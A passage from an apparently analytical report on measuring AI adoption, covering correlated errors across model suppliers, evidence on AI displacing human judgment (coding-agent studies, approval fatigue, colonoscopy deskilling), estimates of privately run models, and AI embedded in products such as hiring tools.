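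As a baseline, they reported that random pairs of responses scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, consider this baseline too low because the two texts usually answer different requests. They compared responses that answered the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs typically scored about 0.7, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains.

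The two teams also disagree about the original study's main example. Jiang and colleagues reported that metaphors about time fell into two groups, rivers and weavers. When Schaeffer and colleagues had a Claude model label 2,150 responses from 43 of the original study's models, 90% used a river and 3% used weaving. This corrects the original description but doesn't make the models look more varied. However, time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics in Schaeffer and colleagues' own tests.

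It is still unclear whether people would be more original, since the river is also among the oldest human metaphors for time. The original study had no human comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect one from paid online workers but didn't use it because they suspected AI had written most of the responses. Kim and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Wenger and Kenett that compared models with people and found the models' creative responses much more alike. There is fairly good evidence that models share a common first idea, but weaker evidence that people are more original.

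### Different instructions, or one good model

Companies that use the same model may not get identical decisions, because they give it different instructions and data. Schaeffer and colleagues tested five rewordings of a request for a metaphor on 15 models. The strongest ones, such as telling the model to write as a poet known for startling imagery, cut the most common idea's share from 48% to about 35% of the responses that a model could classify. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to about 4, which could be due to chance. Kim and colleagues cite research on computer code in which changing the prompt and other settings didn't make a model's output more varied.

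Instructions and data probably help most when the right decision depends on local facts. Two banks that give the same model different lending rules and customer records may well reach different decisions. But if the model gets a tax law wrong, it will probably make the same mistake at both banks.

A single well-tested model may also do less harm than several poor ones. Suppose one model makes a dangerous mistake with 2% of patients, while three others each do so with 10%, independently. If every patient gets one opinion, the single model harms 20 patients in 1,000 and the three models harm 100. If every patient gets three opinions and one correct opinion is enough to prevent harm, the three poor models harm 1 patient in 1,000, and the single model still harms 20. The better arrangement depends on whether people get a second opinion and whether the models' errors are as independent as the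 example assumes.

Kim and colleagues found some support for using the best models even if they are alike. In a simulation where each firm filled one job, firms made the best hires when they used recent models from five companies, although these were more alike than models chosen at random. Among the simulated markets that used AI, hires were worst when all firms used one randomly chosen model.

Hedden and Raghavan add that bias may be easier to find and remove when outcomes depend on one ranking than when they depend on many. They also simulated a shared system that averages all the firms' estimates. It picked better candidates than the firms did separately, and the separate firms did better than an ordinary shared algorithm. Building the averaging system would mean collecting every firm's information, which may cost too much.

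Hedden and Raghavan's strongest argument against a shared system is that if it always recommends what currently looks best, an option that starts with a few unlucky results may never be tried again. They prove that, over a long enough period, separate groups that each learn from their own experience identify the better of two options more often than one group that pools all its experience. Large platforms reduce this problem by deliberately showing some options that look less promising.

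### What token shares leave out

An analyst could extend the Herfindahl index to include shared errors:

M = Σᵢ Σⱼ sᵢ · sⱼ · rᵢⱼ

Here s is a supplier's share of decisions, and rᵢⱼ is the probability that models from suppliers i and j give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. The ordinary index is the special case in which r is 1 within a supplier and 0 between suppliers. With shares of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, and Helm's average agreement of 60% between suppliers, M is 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.6 = 0.72. The effective number of suppliers falls from 3.3 to 1.4. Part of this drop is due to chance, since models guessing at random among three wrong answers would agree often enough to lower the effective number to 1.9. The calculation assumes that a supplier's models always repeat their own errors and that exam questions resemble real decisions.

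Leaderboards already contain much of the data needed to estimate r, because they test many models on the same questions. Kim and colleagues urge leaderboard operators to track how models' errors correlate as well as each model's accuracy. Estimates would be better if they used models as companies deploy them, with each company's own instructions and records. Developers would have to disclose which base models and training data they used before anyone could tell whether correlated errors come from shared origins or coincidence.

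Shares of decisions are harder to obtain than shares of tokens. Calculating them requires knowing which model each bank or hospital uses, what it uses the model for, and how many cases the model decides, even when the model is part of a product whose name doesn't identify it. New York City already requires companies to audit their hiring algorithms, but an audit of one employer can't show whether its competitors reject the same applicants. That would require linking results across employers.

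## Displacement of human judgment

To tell whether AI has displaced someone's judgment, a researcher has to know who made the decision before, who makes it now, and whether that person could assess the AI's output and did so. Records of AI use leave out most of this information. For example, a caseworker at a housing charity might paste 40 applications for one flat into Claude, ask for a ranking and offer the flat to the family at the top. If the charity used to allocate flats by date of application, Claude displaced no judgment. If a committee debates the ranking before the charity offers the flat, the committee still makes the decision. And if the caseworker had already read all 40 applications and agreed with Claude's choice, she did assess the output, but the chat would not show it.

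The table shows how much of this a token count and a full transcript can contain.

| Question | Token count | Transcript |
|---|---|---|
| Who decided before? | Nothing | Only what the user happens to mention |
| Who decides now? | Nothing | Who made the choices within the conversation |
| Could the person assess the output? | Whether there was too much to read | Signs of expertise, such as precise instructions |
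| Did the person assess it? | Nothing | Corrections and questions, but not silent reading |

Anthropic has produced most of the studies that come closest to answering these questions, because it holds the transcripts and can also study its own staff.

### Planning and execution in Claude Code

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. For each session, a Claude model listed the meaningful decisions and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take and what counts as done) and 20% of the execution decisions (details such as which files to change and what code to write).

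Separating the choice of goal from the choice of means is more informative than a single autonomy score. Claude made 80% of execution decisions, but these displaced human judgment only if a person would otherwise have made them. A professional programmer used to make such choices herself, whereas an accountant who has never written Python might have kept using a spreadsheet without Claude. In an earlier survey, Anthropic's engineers and researchers reported that 27% of their work with Claude consisted of tasks nobody would otherwise have done.

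The percentages also count all decisions equally. If Claude makes three of the ten planning decisions for a dentist's booking system, those three might all concern the layout of the calendar, or they might include how long to keep patients' records.

The study has some evidence on whether users could assess the output. The model rated each user's expertise at the task on a five-point scale, based partly on what the user asked Claude to verify and who corrected whom. A typical prompt from a novice led to about five actions and 600 words of output, while one from an expert led to 12 actions and 3,200 words. Long stretches of unattended output were therefore most common among the people best able to judge it, which counts against treating them as a sign of displaced judgment. But much of the gap probably reflects differences in the work. After the researchers controlled for the kind of work,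 its value, the user's occupation and other factors, each step up the scale was associated with 13% more output per prompt, or about 63% more from novice to expert.

Expertise also affected results. Novices' sessions ended in success backed by hard evidence, such as passing tests, 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or higher. Anthropic suggests watching this gap, because a smaller one would mean that models are starting to supply judgment that users now bring. The gap seems a better indicator of displacement than any volume figure, although users who check everything silently may be rated less expert than they are.

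The study excludes sessions in which Claude Code runs inside automated systems without a person typing. Anthropic says such use is substantial, and people probably assess Claude's work the least in these sessions. The researchers also could not see whether anyone used the code afterwards.

### More output than anyone can read

By August 2026, the agents that Anthropic's employees directed were running for six hours for every hour the employees worked. In the company's research organisations the ratio was 19 to one, according to Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*. Wilmers and colleagues, whose October 2026 study of Anthropic's staff produced the figure, assumed a 40-hour working week and added up the running time of all agents and their subagents, excluding waits of more than 30 minutes, as Diario TI's *Anthropic registra una menor proporción de contrataciones técnicas iniciales*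 explains. An engineer who runs six agents side by side throughout the working week has a ratio of six to one, even if all six keep repeating the same failed test.

The study's estimate of reading time is better evidence of whether people could assess the output. It found that non-technical staff would need half their week to read everything, but the time varies widely between departments. According to Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, a week's output would take 12 hours to read in marketing and communications, 26 in legal and policy work, 43 in finance and accounting, and 424 in engineering and research, which is more than the 168 hours in a week. These figures assume 0.75 words per token and a reading speed of 250 words a minute, which is fast for code.

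The same assumptions give the largest share of the output that a person could have read:

share = 15,000 · h / (0.75 · T)

Here h is the number of hours spent reading, 15,000 is the number of words read per hour, and T is the number of output tokens. The 424 hours correspond to about 8.5 million tokens a week. An engineer who read for 40 hours that week would get through about 9% of them. A token count can rule out that someone read everything, and this is the only question about judgment on which it is direct evidence. But the count must be of output tokens per person, and a low count doesn't show that anyone read anything.

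People can also assess work without reading all of it. A newspaper editor doesn't read her reporters' notes, and much of what a coding agent writes is commands, test results and abandoned attempts. Diario TI reports that Wilmers and colleagues found no difference between code written by people and code written by agents on several signs of later correction or removal. These signs don't capture every aspect of quality, but they give some reason to think that Anthropic's checks on the code were adequate.

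According to Hochstein, some employees use one AI agent to review another's output or to sort the requests they get from other agents. Each review uses more tokens and leaves less for a person to read, so a rising token count can reflect both more checking and less human judgment.

People are still involved, however. *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that agents spent about 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions waiting for a person, and that the share of sessions employees spent on managing agents rose from 10% to 22%. The waiting time doesn't show how carefully people looked once they came back. One engineer complained that agents ask for trivial help and report real emergencies in the same tone. Someone with several agents waiting could easily give both kinds of request the same brief attention.

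The staff study is unusual because it includes evidence of who made the decisions before AI did. A product design team used to write short texts, such as the greetings on Claude.ai, until AI took over in the spring and the team moved on to writing prompts and tests for Claude. AI also increasingly reviews purchase requests, a job administrative staff used to do. If nobody checks those reviews before the money is spent, AI has displaced human judgment in the strict sense. Neither case would stand out in a token total, because greetings and purchase reviews are both short.

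### Approval and attention

Records of approval are limited evidence of human assessment, because a person does not always have to accept or reject what the agent proposes. By default, Claude Code asks before it runs a command or changes a file, but users can switch to automatic approval. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), another Anthropic study, found that new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of their sessions, and the most experienced users in more than 40%. According to the study, part of the rise may come from people adjusting the product to their preferences as they get to know it.

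Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something looks wrong. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users interrupted more during complex tasks, when one would want them to pay attention.

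People can approve each step by hand while exercising very little judgment. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. In the planning study, a typical session had about four prompts, each followed by around ten actions, so a user could face up to 40 requests for approval. A programmer who clicked "approve" 40 times while talking on the phone would be recorded as having overseen every action, while a colleague who turned the requests off and watched the screen would leave no record of oversight unless she interrupted.

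Interruptions are better evidence of human judgment, because someone must have noticed something to interrupt. A session without interruptions is hard to interpret, since it may just have gone well.

In a warning reported by Inc. Russia, a Drexel University professor thinks reliable AI makes this worse. After months without trouble, employees learn that checking rarely changes the result, yet they are still responsible when the system fails. If an AI makes one mistake in 200 cases and each check takes five minutes, a person spends almost 17 hours, on average, to find one mistake. Skipping the checks may be sensible for meeting summaries but reckless for drug doses, and the approval records could look the same in both cases.

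### Personal decisions in chat

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain et al., 2026) examined 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025 for signs that AI was displacing users' judgment. It defines people as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments don't reflect their own values, or their actions conflict with those values. Transcripts rarely show what people value or what they do afterwards, so the study mostly measures the potential for disempowerment.

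*Disempowerment Patterns in Real-World AI Usage* includes two categories that come close to displaced judgment. In the first, users leave moral judgments to Claude, and in the second, they leave it personal decisions or actions that depend on their values. The paper reports severe cases in about 1 in 2,100 conversations for the first and 1 in 6,000 for the second. For actions, a case counts as severe only if the user hands over many decisions in different areas of life. Regularly asking Claude what to do about important decisions counts as moderate.

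In some conversations, users asked Claude for romantic messages over 50 to 100 exchanges or more. Claude supplied the wording, the emojis and advice such as waiting three or four hours before replying. The users apparently sent the messages with few changes and came back for the next one. Some people later wrote that they regretted messages Claude had drafted, using phrases like "it wasn't me".

Transcripts rarely show what users do after a conversation, but they can show that a user came to regret it. Using such expressions of regret, Sharma and colleagues found actions at odds with the user's values in 0.018% of conversations, or about 270 in the sample. They consider this a lower bound, because people who regret a message may never return to tell Claude. The figure is even less complete as a measure of displaced judgment, because it misses people who let Claude decide what to say and are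 happy with the results, such as a man who sends 40 scripted messages and regrets none of them.

Sharma and colleagues would not necessarily call him disempowered, since they don't regard deference as a loss in itself. User satisfaction wouldn't identify the problem cases. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a higher share of positive ratings than average. These conversations also became more common in that set between late 2024 and late 2025, though the mix of users who send ratings may have changed.

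The classifier's accuracy is hard to judge from the published test. More than 95% of its ratings fell within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, so a "moderate" rating counts as close even if the human chose "mild" or "severe".

The differences between topics are probably more reliable than the exact rates. Moderate or severe potential of any kind, including the potential for false beliefs, appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle. It appeared in less than 1% of conversations on software development, which made up around 40% of the sample and tends to use many tokens. An analyst who looked for displaced judgment in the topics that use the most tokens would therefore mostly be examining the wrong conversations, at least for judgments about values.

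### What people say about their skills

A person who has lost the relevant skill can no longer assess AI output, however carefully she reads it. In Anthropic's survey of about 9,700 Claude users, published in June 2026, 68% said they learned more with AI. The share was about the same among people who most often handed whole tasks to Claude, and they were also more likely to say that AI had made their skills more valuable.

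Anthropic cautions that these are self-assessments and don't rule out lost skill. The survey didn't test what people could do without Claude. A translator who has Claude write her first drafts might learn a lot of medical vocabulary while slowly losing the ability to draft. People also misjudge how AI affects their work. In the trial mentioned earlier, developers thought AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down.

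Anthropic's own engineers were less positive in the company's earlier research. Entrepreneur's *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI* reports that many worried about losing deeper skills such as writing and critiquing code. They would need to be able to critique code to check Claude's work. These are also self-reports, so they can't establish whether the engineers' skills declined.

### Doctors who worked with AI

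Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) directly measured doctors' skill at colonoscopy before and after AI became part of routine practice at four Polish centres. The AI marks suspicious growths on the video image during the examination. The study examined only procedures done without AI, 1,443 in all, by 19 experienced doctors, as The Decoder reported. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of the procedures before the AI was introduced and in 22.4% of those afterwards.

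The drop of six percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5, according to HMP Global Learning Network, so the true effect could be small or very large. In a GI & Hepatology News interview on The Hospitalist's website, Budzyń and Romańczyk said they saw the drop in several centres and among most of the doctors, each of whom had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. One or two careless doctors are therefore unlikely to have caused it.

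The study was retrospective and observational, as Zhou (2025) notes. The doctors may have had different patients or heavier workloads in the later period. The odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but other differences between the periods could have contributed. The study also involved only one AI system. It therefore provides decent evidence that skill can fade in this way, but much weaker evidence of how often this happens.

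This case is very hard to capture with token measures. The AI processed video without using language-model tokens, so its use would be missing from every total discussed so far. The decline appeared in procedures done without AI, so even a perfect log of the system would show when each doctor began using it but contain nothing about those procedures. Researchers could find the decline only in the medical records of those procedures.

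The doctors still had to judge each spot the AI marked, so they hadn't handed over their decisions either. But their ability to find growths themselves, which they need to notice when the AI misses one, seems to have weakened. A record of who was making the decisions would not have shown this decline.

The study resembles the withdrawal test, except that the doctors had no set period to readjust. They might have recovered with a few months of practice, and their lasting dependence would then be less than six points.

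### When displacement is a gain

AI advice can also improve judgment. Budzyń and colleagues note that regular work with AI could in principle train doctors instead of weakening their skills. Doctors may also do better with AI than they did alone. In the British COLO-DETECT trial, AI assistance increased the average number of adenomas that doctors found per procedure (The Hospitalist, 2025).

Whether patients gain overall depends on how often the AI is available. Let G be the rise in the detection rate when doctors use the AI, L the fall when they work without it, and p the share of procedures that use it. Average detection improves if

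p > L / (G + L)

If L is six points, as in the Polish study, and G is also assumed to be six, patients benefit on average when more than half of procedures use the AI. If nine in ten use it, the average rises by 4.8 points, even though the doctors perform worse without it. A hospital with frequent equipment failures would benefit less.

Some lost skills hardly matter. Sharma and colleagues give the example of a person who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. Human judgment can also be poor to begin with. If the housing charity's caseworker used to favour families who wrote fluent English, a ranking by need could be fairer even if she never checks it. Claude could also improve her judgment without deciding anything for her, for instance by pointing out that she had overlooked a child's disability, which she would then weigh herself.

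Some concerns about displacement remain even when AI makes better decisions. Kulveit and colleagues' argument about lost influence still applies, because people who no longer take part in decisions have less power to change them. A family the charity turns down may also want an explanation from someone who knows why.

The gain may also depend on people who learned their work before AI could do it. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that junior employees' share of technical hires at Anthropic fell from 27% to 9%, while hiring managers put more weight on judgment. Hochstein points out that an industry that stops hiring junior engineers will eventually run out of senior ones. Anthropic can hire experienced people trained at other companies, but the industry as a whole can't do that for long.

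## Models run on personal devices and private servers

A doctor who doesn't want to send patients' notes to an outside company can run a language model on her practice's own computer. Her use would be missing from the company totals and usage indices described so far. How much this distorts the figures depends on how many people and companies run models privately, and what they use them for.

### Who can count the tokens

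People can use a model outside its developer's own service in four main ways.

A model may come with a phone, browser or operating system. When a website first calls one of Chrome's AI functions, for example, the browser tests the computer's graphics processor and downloads a suitable version of Gemini Nano, Google's small model, according to Google's *Understand built-in model management in Chrome*. The model then runs on the user's computer. Google can count the downloads and could have the browser report how many tokens the model processes, but Google doesn't seem to publish either number.

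People can also download open-weight models and run them on their own computers, often with a free program called Ollama. The website that supplies a model can count downloads but not token use, which only the user's computer can record.

A company may run an open-weight model on machines it owns or rents. The company's logs can be as detailed as any developer's and can show which employee made each request. If it rents the machines, the cloud provider knows how many processors it has rented out but normally has no token count.

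Finally, a commercial host may run an open-weight model for paying customers. This use is the best documented of the four, because hosts count tokens for billing. Aubakirova and colleagues could use such counts to measure open-weight models' share of the tokens processed through OpenRouter.

Estimates of open-weight models' share of the whole market are poor. In September 2025 Tunguz put it at 1% to 3% of all inference. In a footnote, he estimates a world total of 88 trillion tokens a day, but the only tokens he counts as open-weight are an assumed 5% of Google's traffic, or 1.65 trillion. He doesn't count the 12 trillion he assigns to Together AI and five similar hosts as open-weight. If those five also run open-weight models, as Together AI does, his numbers give a share of about 16%.

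### Memory and speed

A device has to hold all of a model's parameters in memory to run it. A model with 7 billion parameters takes 14 GB if each parameter uses two bytes, which is more than most phones can spare. A form of compression called quantization can store each parameter in about four bits, which cuts this to roughly 4 GB but makes the model slightly less accurate.

Speed depends mainly on how fast the device can read its memory, because it has to read the parameters again for every token it generates. This gives a simple upper limit:

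tokens per second ≤ B / W

B is the memory bandwidth in gigabytes per second, and W is the size in gigabytes of the parameters the model reads for each token. *Intelligence per Watt* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) lists the memory and bandwidth of several devices. The last column of the table gives the formula's result for a model with 4 billion parameters of four bits each, which takes 2 GB.

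| Device | Memory | Bandwidth | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone 16 Pro | 8 GB | 60 GB/s | 30 tokens a second |
| Mac Studio with M4 Max chip | 128 GB | 546 GB/s | 273 tokens a second |
| Nvidia B200, a data-centre chip | 192 GB | 8,000 GB/s | 4,000 tokens a second |

Thirty tokens a second is about five times as fast as most people read, so a phone can in principle hold a conversation. But longer reasoning is a problem. In tests by Saad-Falcon and colleagues, the iPhone took 37 seconds on average to answer a question with a model of this size. The Mac took 3.5 seconds and was somewhat more accurate.

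In *Sustainability Is Not Linear*, Ehsani, Giamattei and colleagues (2026) ran eight models on a Samsung Galaxy S25 Ultra, an expensive phone. Models with up to about 3 billion parameters were fast enough for interactive use. Those with 8 or 9 billion took more than ten seconds to produce a summary of at most 100 tokens. The researchers used only the phone's main processor, so software that also uses its AI chip might be faster.

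The model OLMoE has 7 billion parameters but uses only some of them for each token, and it ran about as fast as models with 1 or 2 billion. It still needs enough memory to hold all 7 billion.

Agents are much harder to run on a phone. *CORE*, a 2025 paper on phone agents, reports that a 7-billion-parameter model on a Xiaomi 15 Pro needed an average of about 140 seconds of model time for each task in a simple app launcher.

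Many laptops can't run even the small built-in models. According to Google's *The Prompt API*, Gemini Nano in Chrome needs 22 GB of free disk space and either more than 4 GB of graphics memory or 16 GB of ordinary memory with at least four processor cores. Google extended the model to computers without a suitable graphics processor in October 2025 (Google, 2025). It did not support Chrome on phones, though *Intent to Ship*, a notice to the browser's developers, mentions a prototype for Android.

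### How many requests local models could handle

Saad-Falcon and colleagues tested more than 20 local models, which they define as those using at most 20 billion parameters per token. The test questions included 500,000 real ChatGPT prompts, 500,000 reasoning problems and two sets of exam questions. On the chat prompts, a local model succeeded if a language model acting as judge rated its answer at least as good as that of the much larger Qwen3-235B. On the other questions, its answer had to match the reference answer.

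The best-known result is that local models could handle 88.7% of these queries. A query counted as handled if any of the models succeeded, so to match that rate a user would need a way to pick the right model for each query in advance. The best single model handled 71.3%, up from 23.2% for the best one in 2023.

The paper also gives two figures, 88.3% and 63.0%, for the share of reasoning problems that at least one local model could solve. The lower figure may cover fewer models, but using it would make the overall share about 81%.

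The 71.3% figure is for GPT-OSS-120B, which has 120 billion total parameters and needs a machine like the 128 GB Mac. Qwen3-4B, which fits on an ordinary laptop, averaged 49.6% across the four sets of questions, and a compressed version on the iPhone got 38% right on a smaller selection. The 71.3% therefore reflects the best desktop hardware people can buy rather than the devices most people own.

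Local models also did better on everyday chat than on hard professional questions. GPT-OSS-120B succeeded on 89% of chat prompts about medical practice but only 48% of graduate-level questions in the same field. For law, the figures were 87% and 44%. Doctors and lawyers have strong reasons to keep their data on their own machines, but they may have to give up some privacy to get better answers to hard questions.

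All of these queries were questions without follow-ups, whereas agents use most of the tokens on platforms such as OpenRouter. A small additional test covered 245 agent tasks. MiniMax-M2.5, an open-weight model, completed 37.5% of the tasks in a command-line test on the Mac and 39.7% on a server with eight data-centre chips, but the Mac took 11 times as long. Both machines ran the same model, so the test doesn't show how local models compare with the best closed ones. Even if local models could handle 70% of people's questions, they might be suited to a much smaller share of the world's tokens.

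### Downloads, devices and surveys

Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models, publishes download counts. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 language models there and found 2.04 billion downloads by March 2026, six times as many as a year earlier. The report also gives a total of more than 3 billion, without explaining the difference.

A download here means any request to the server that holds the model's files, including requests by software. A start-up's testing system that fetches a small model from scratch 100 times a day would add about 3,000 downloads a month, even if nobody reads the output. A hospital group that downloads a model once and offers it to 5,000 employees would add only one download.

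Monthly download counts are too high to represent new users. Alibaba's Qwen models had 153.6 million downloads in February 2026 alone. Six small Qwen3 models had 32.9 million downloads that month, about as many as six other developers' models combined. Lambert and Brand note that automated testing inflates the counts of small models in particular. The counts also leave out some use, because cloud companies keep their own copies of popular models and some people download from other sites, such as ModelScope.

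Researchers can remove duplicate downloads from the counts, as *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) does using Hugging Face's internal records, which it calls more precise than the public data. But the corrected counts still don't show how often anyone used a downloaded model. *Learning From the Best* (2026), a study of popular models, found only a weak rank correlation (0.36) between a model's downloads and the number of users who "like" it, which suggests that at least one of the two is a poor guide to what people value.

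Lambert and Brand argue that their other usage data broadly agree with download counts. The agreement holds for the rise of Chinese models but is weaker for individual developers. Meta's Llama models gained about 150 million downloads between September 2025 and March 2026. Over roughly the same period, they dropped out of Lambert and Brand's OpenRouter data, which cover the ten most-used open models each month. Either people run Llama mostly on private machines or software makes many of the downloads, and it's impossible to tell which from the counts.

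Download counts from Ollama's model library have the same weaknesses, and adding them to Hugging Face's could count the same person twice.

Device shipments are an even less direct measure of use. Suppose a manufacturer sells 100 million laptops, of which 60 million meet Chrome's requirements for running Gemini Nano. If a tenth of those laptops' owners visit a website that triggers the download, 6 million laptops have the model. If a tenth of those 6 million owners use it every week, it has 600,000 regular users. A report of 100 million "AI-ready" laptops would be accurate, but treating that figure as a count of regular users would overstate use more than 160-fold. Google's published requirements show which computers can run Gemini Nano, but they don't show how many computers run it.

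Researchers can survey software developers about their actual use of local models. But a yes-or-no question doesn't distinguish someone who tried Ollama once from someone whose computer runs it all day, and developers' use is unlikely to be representative of use by doctors, lawyers or teenagers.

### Scans of reachable servers

Security researchers can find some private models directly by scanning the internet for servers whose responses match Ollama's. The most quoted result is from SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, which found 175,108 servers in 130 countries over 293 days. This total is cumulative, and 36% of the servers appeared only once.

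Daily scans over a year in *Ollama in the Wild* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) show how much the counting method matters. They found 152,137 different addresses in total but only 16,059 on the last day, in February 2026. Half of the addresses appeared on five days or fewer. Some of these servers probably existed only briefly, while others may have stayed online but changed address, and so been counted more than once in the total.

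The daily count rose by 53% over the year, much more slowly than OpenRouter or Google's API grew, but this doesn't show that private use grew slowly. By default, Ollama accepts requests only from the computer it runs on, so a scan can't detect a standard installation. The scans mostly find servers whose owners exposed them to the internet, often by mistake. If every owner fixed the settings, the count would fall to almost zero without any change in use. The count also leaves out companies that use other software, such as vLLM.

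Still, the scans are a rare source of data on which models people run privately. SentinelLABS found that Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2 were the top three model families however it weighted the servers. Xu and colleagues classed 46% of the models they observed as Llama and 21% as Qwen2. Thousands of separately owned machines may therefore share the same errors, much as customers of a single company would.

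The Llama figure probably overstates how many models share a common origin. One Mistral model was common enough that a Mistral family would have ranked among the ten largest, but the list has no such family, so the scan seems to have counted the model under another name. The scan apparently grouped models by how they are built rather than by who trained them.

Private hosting changes what people depend on. The developer of an open-weight model can't switch off a copy that is already on a clinic's computer, and the copy will still work if the developer goes bankrupt. But many "private" servers are in someone else's data centre. In the year of scans by Xu and colleagues, ten cloud and hosting companies accounted for about 47% of observations.

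### How many tokens could be missing

None of these figures gives the number of tokens that private machines process, but a rough calculation can show what is plausible. Assume that 50 million devices each generate 30 tokens a second for ten minutes a day. Over a 30-day month they produce

50 million × 30 × 600 × 30 = 27 trillion tokens

or about 0.8% of the total Google gave in May 2026. All three inputs are guesses, apart from the speed, which matches the upper limit for a small model on an iPhone. Ten minutes a day is quite a lot for a phone, since at the 9.5 watts Saad-Falcon and colleagues measured it would use roughly a tenth of the battery.

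The table varies the assumptions.

| Assumed situation | Machines | Tokens per second | Time per day | Trillions a month | Compared with Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few people use local models | 10 million | 15 | 2 minutes | 0.5 | 0.02% |
| Starting case | 50 million | 30 | 10 minutes | 27 | 0.8% |
| Built-in features on most phones | 1 billion | 30 | 1 minute | 54 | 1.7% |
| Widespread regular use | 500 million | 30 | 10 minutes | 270 | 8.4% |
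| Powerful desktops running agents | 5 million | 100 | 4 hours | 216 | 6.8% |
| Company servers, low estimate | 100,000 chips | 1,000 | 8 hours | 86 | 2.7% |
| Company servers, high estimate | 1 million chips | 1,000 | 8 hours | 864 | 27% |

The largest uncertainty comes from company servers, because one chip can serve many people at once. The chip reads a model's parameters from memory once and uses them for every waiting request. When Saad-Falcon and colleagues had a B200 chip handle 64 requests together instead of one, the energy per answer fell about 12-fold while power use rose about 3.5-fold, which implies roughly 40 times as many answers an hour. A few thousand companies with busy servers could process more tokens than tens of millions of people with phones.

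The comparison with Google also understates private use because the calculation counts only output tokens, while Google's total presumably includes input tokens too. If local models process ten input tokens for every output token, the starting case rises from 27 trillion to 297 trillion tokens, or about 9% of Google's total. The ratio of input to output can be far higher for agents that reread their history. The claim that private devices process less than 1% as many tokens as Google therefore holds only for output tokens and fairly light use.

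All the cases in the table are well below Exponential View's estimate of more than 30 quadrillion tokens a month worldwide, so private use is unlikely to account for much of the world's token volume unless companies run far more servers than the high estimate assumes.

A small share of tokens can still represent many people. In the case with built-in phone features, a billion people use a local model every day, as many as use the Gemini app, but they generate less than 2% as many tokens as Google processes.

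The same is true of important decisions. One good desktop computer could handle all the requests from the triage clinic described earlier. If ten thousand such clinics moved to their own machines, their decisions would disappear from the counted data, but the token totals would barely change.

### Which uses go private, and how trends change

Confidentiality is one reason to run a model on one's own machine. *lm-Meter* (2025), a paper on measuring the speed of language models on devices, argues that local models make it easier to comply with laws such as HIPAA, the US medical privacy law. A therapist summarizing her notes, or a law firm with documents from an unannounced merger, may refuse to send them to an outside server.

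Some people also need a model that works offline, for example on a fishing boat or in a mine, and app makers may want to avoid paying for each request. *Less Is More* (2026), which describes an Android word game with a built-in language model, lists privacy, offline use and the lack of a charge per query as the main attractions. It also describes the drawbacks, such as a 600 MB model repeatedly wrapping its answers in unrequested formatting.

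A private server can be cheaper than a hosted service, but only if it stays busy processing a very high volume of tokens. Suppose a host charges 50 cents per million tokens and a company can buy a server for $6,000. Ignoring electricity, the server pays for itself after 12 billion tokens. That would take almost 13 years at 30 tokens a second around the clock, but less than four months if the server could process 40 times as many tokens per second by handling many requests together. A company that has to sort millions of customer emails therefore has a good reason to buy its own server, whereas an individual usually needs a reason other than price.

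The uncounted uses aren't a random sample. Suppose hospitals install their own models and health questions fall from 4% to 3% of conversations in a usage index. An analyst might conclude that doctors were losing interest in AI when they had just started to rely on it for real patients.

Moving simple requests to local devices would also make people seem to be giving AI larger tasks, even if they were asking for the same things as before. For example, 80 short questions at 1,000 tokens each and 20 long jobs at 20,000 tokens each use 480,000 tokens in total. If all the short questions move to laptops, the number of counted requests falls by 80% but the number of counted tokens falls by only 17%, and the average counted request grows from 4,800 tokens to 20,000.

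If the counted share of tokens fell from 95% to 80% while true volume rose tenfold, the published figures would show an 8.4-fold rise. This error is small compared with the effect of agents, and the counted share may not fall. Small models are improving quickly, which favours private use, but agents work better on fast servers with plenty of memory. Ehsani and colleagues cite research in which a device usually used less energy fetching text from a server than generating it. The share of people using private machines could therefore rise even as those machines' share of tokens falls.

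## AI inside other products and company systems

When a company pays to use another company's model in its own product, the tokens are counted, but the count doesn't show who the output affects. The people affected may never have typed a prompt or heard of the model.

### From the model to a job applicant

Suppose a chain of garden centres advertises for an assistant manager and gets 400 applications. It uses a hiring tool from a small software firm, which rents a Claude model through Bedrock, a service from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, that offers models from many developers. For each applicant, the tool sends the model its scoring instructions, the job description and the CV, about 2,000 tokens in all. The model returns a score and a one-line reason, which take another 50 tokens. The recruiter interviews the top ten applicants from the resulting ranked list and rejects the rest by email.

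The whole round uses 820,000 tokens, about as many as 13 average coding requests on OpenRouter. The table shows what each party would typically know about it.

| Party | Can see | Normally can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Developer (Anthropic) | Presumably how much use of its model AWS sells | The CVs, the scores and the employer |
| Cloud (AWS) | The software firm's account, token counts and bill | Who got the job |
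| Software firm | Every CV and score, and which employer asked | Who got the job, unless the employer enters it in the tool |
| Employer | The ranking and the person it hired | The scoring instructions and the token count |
| Applicant | Her own CV and the email | Her score, and perhaps that a model scored her at all |

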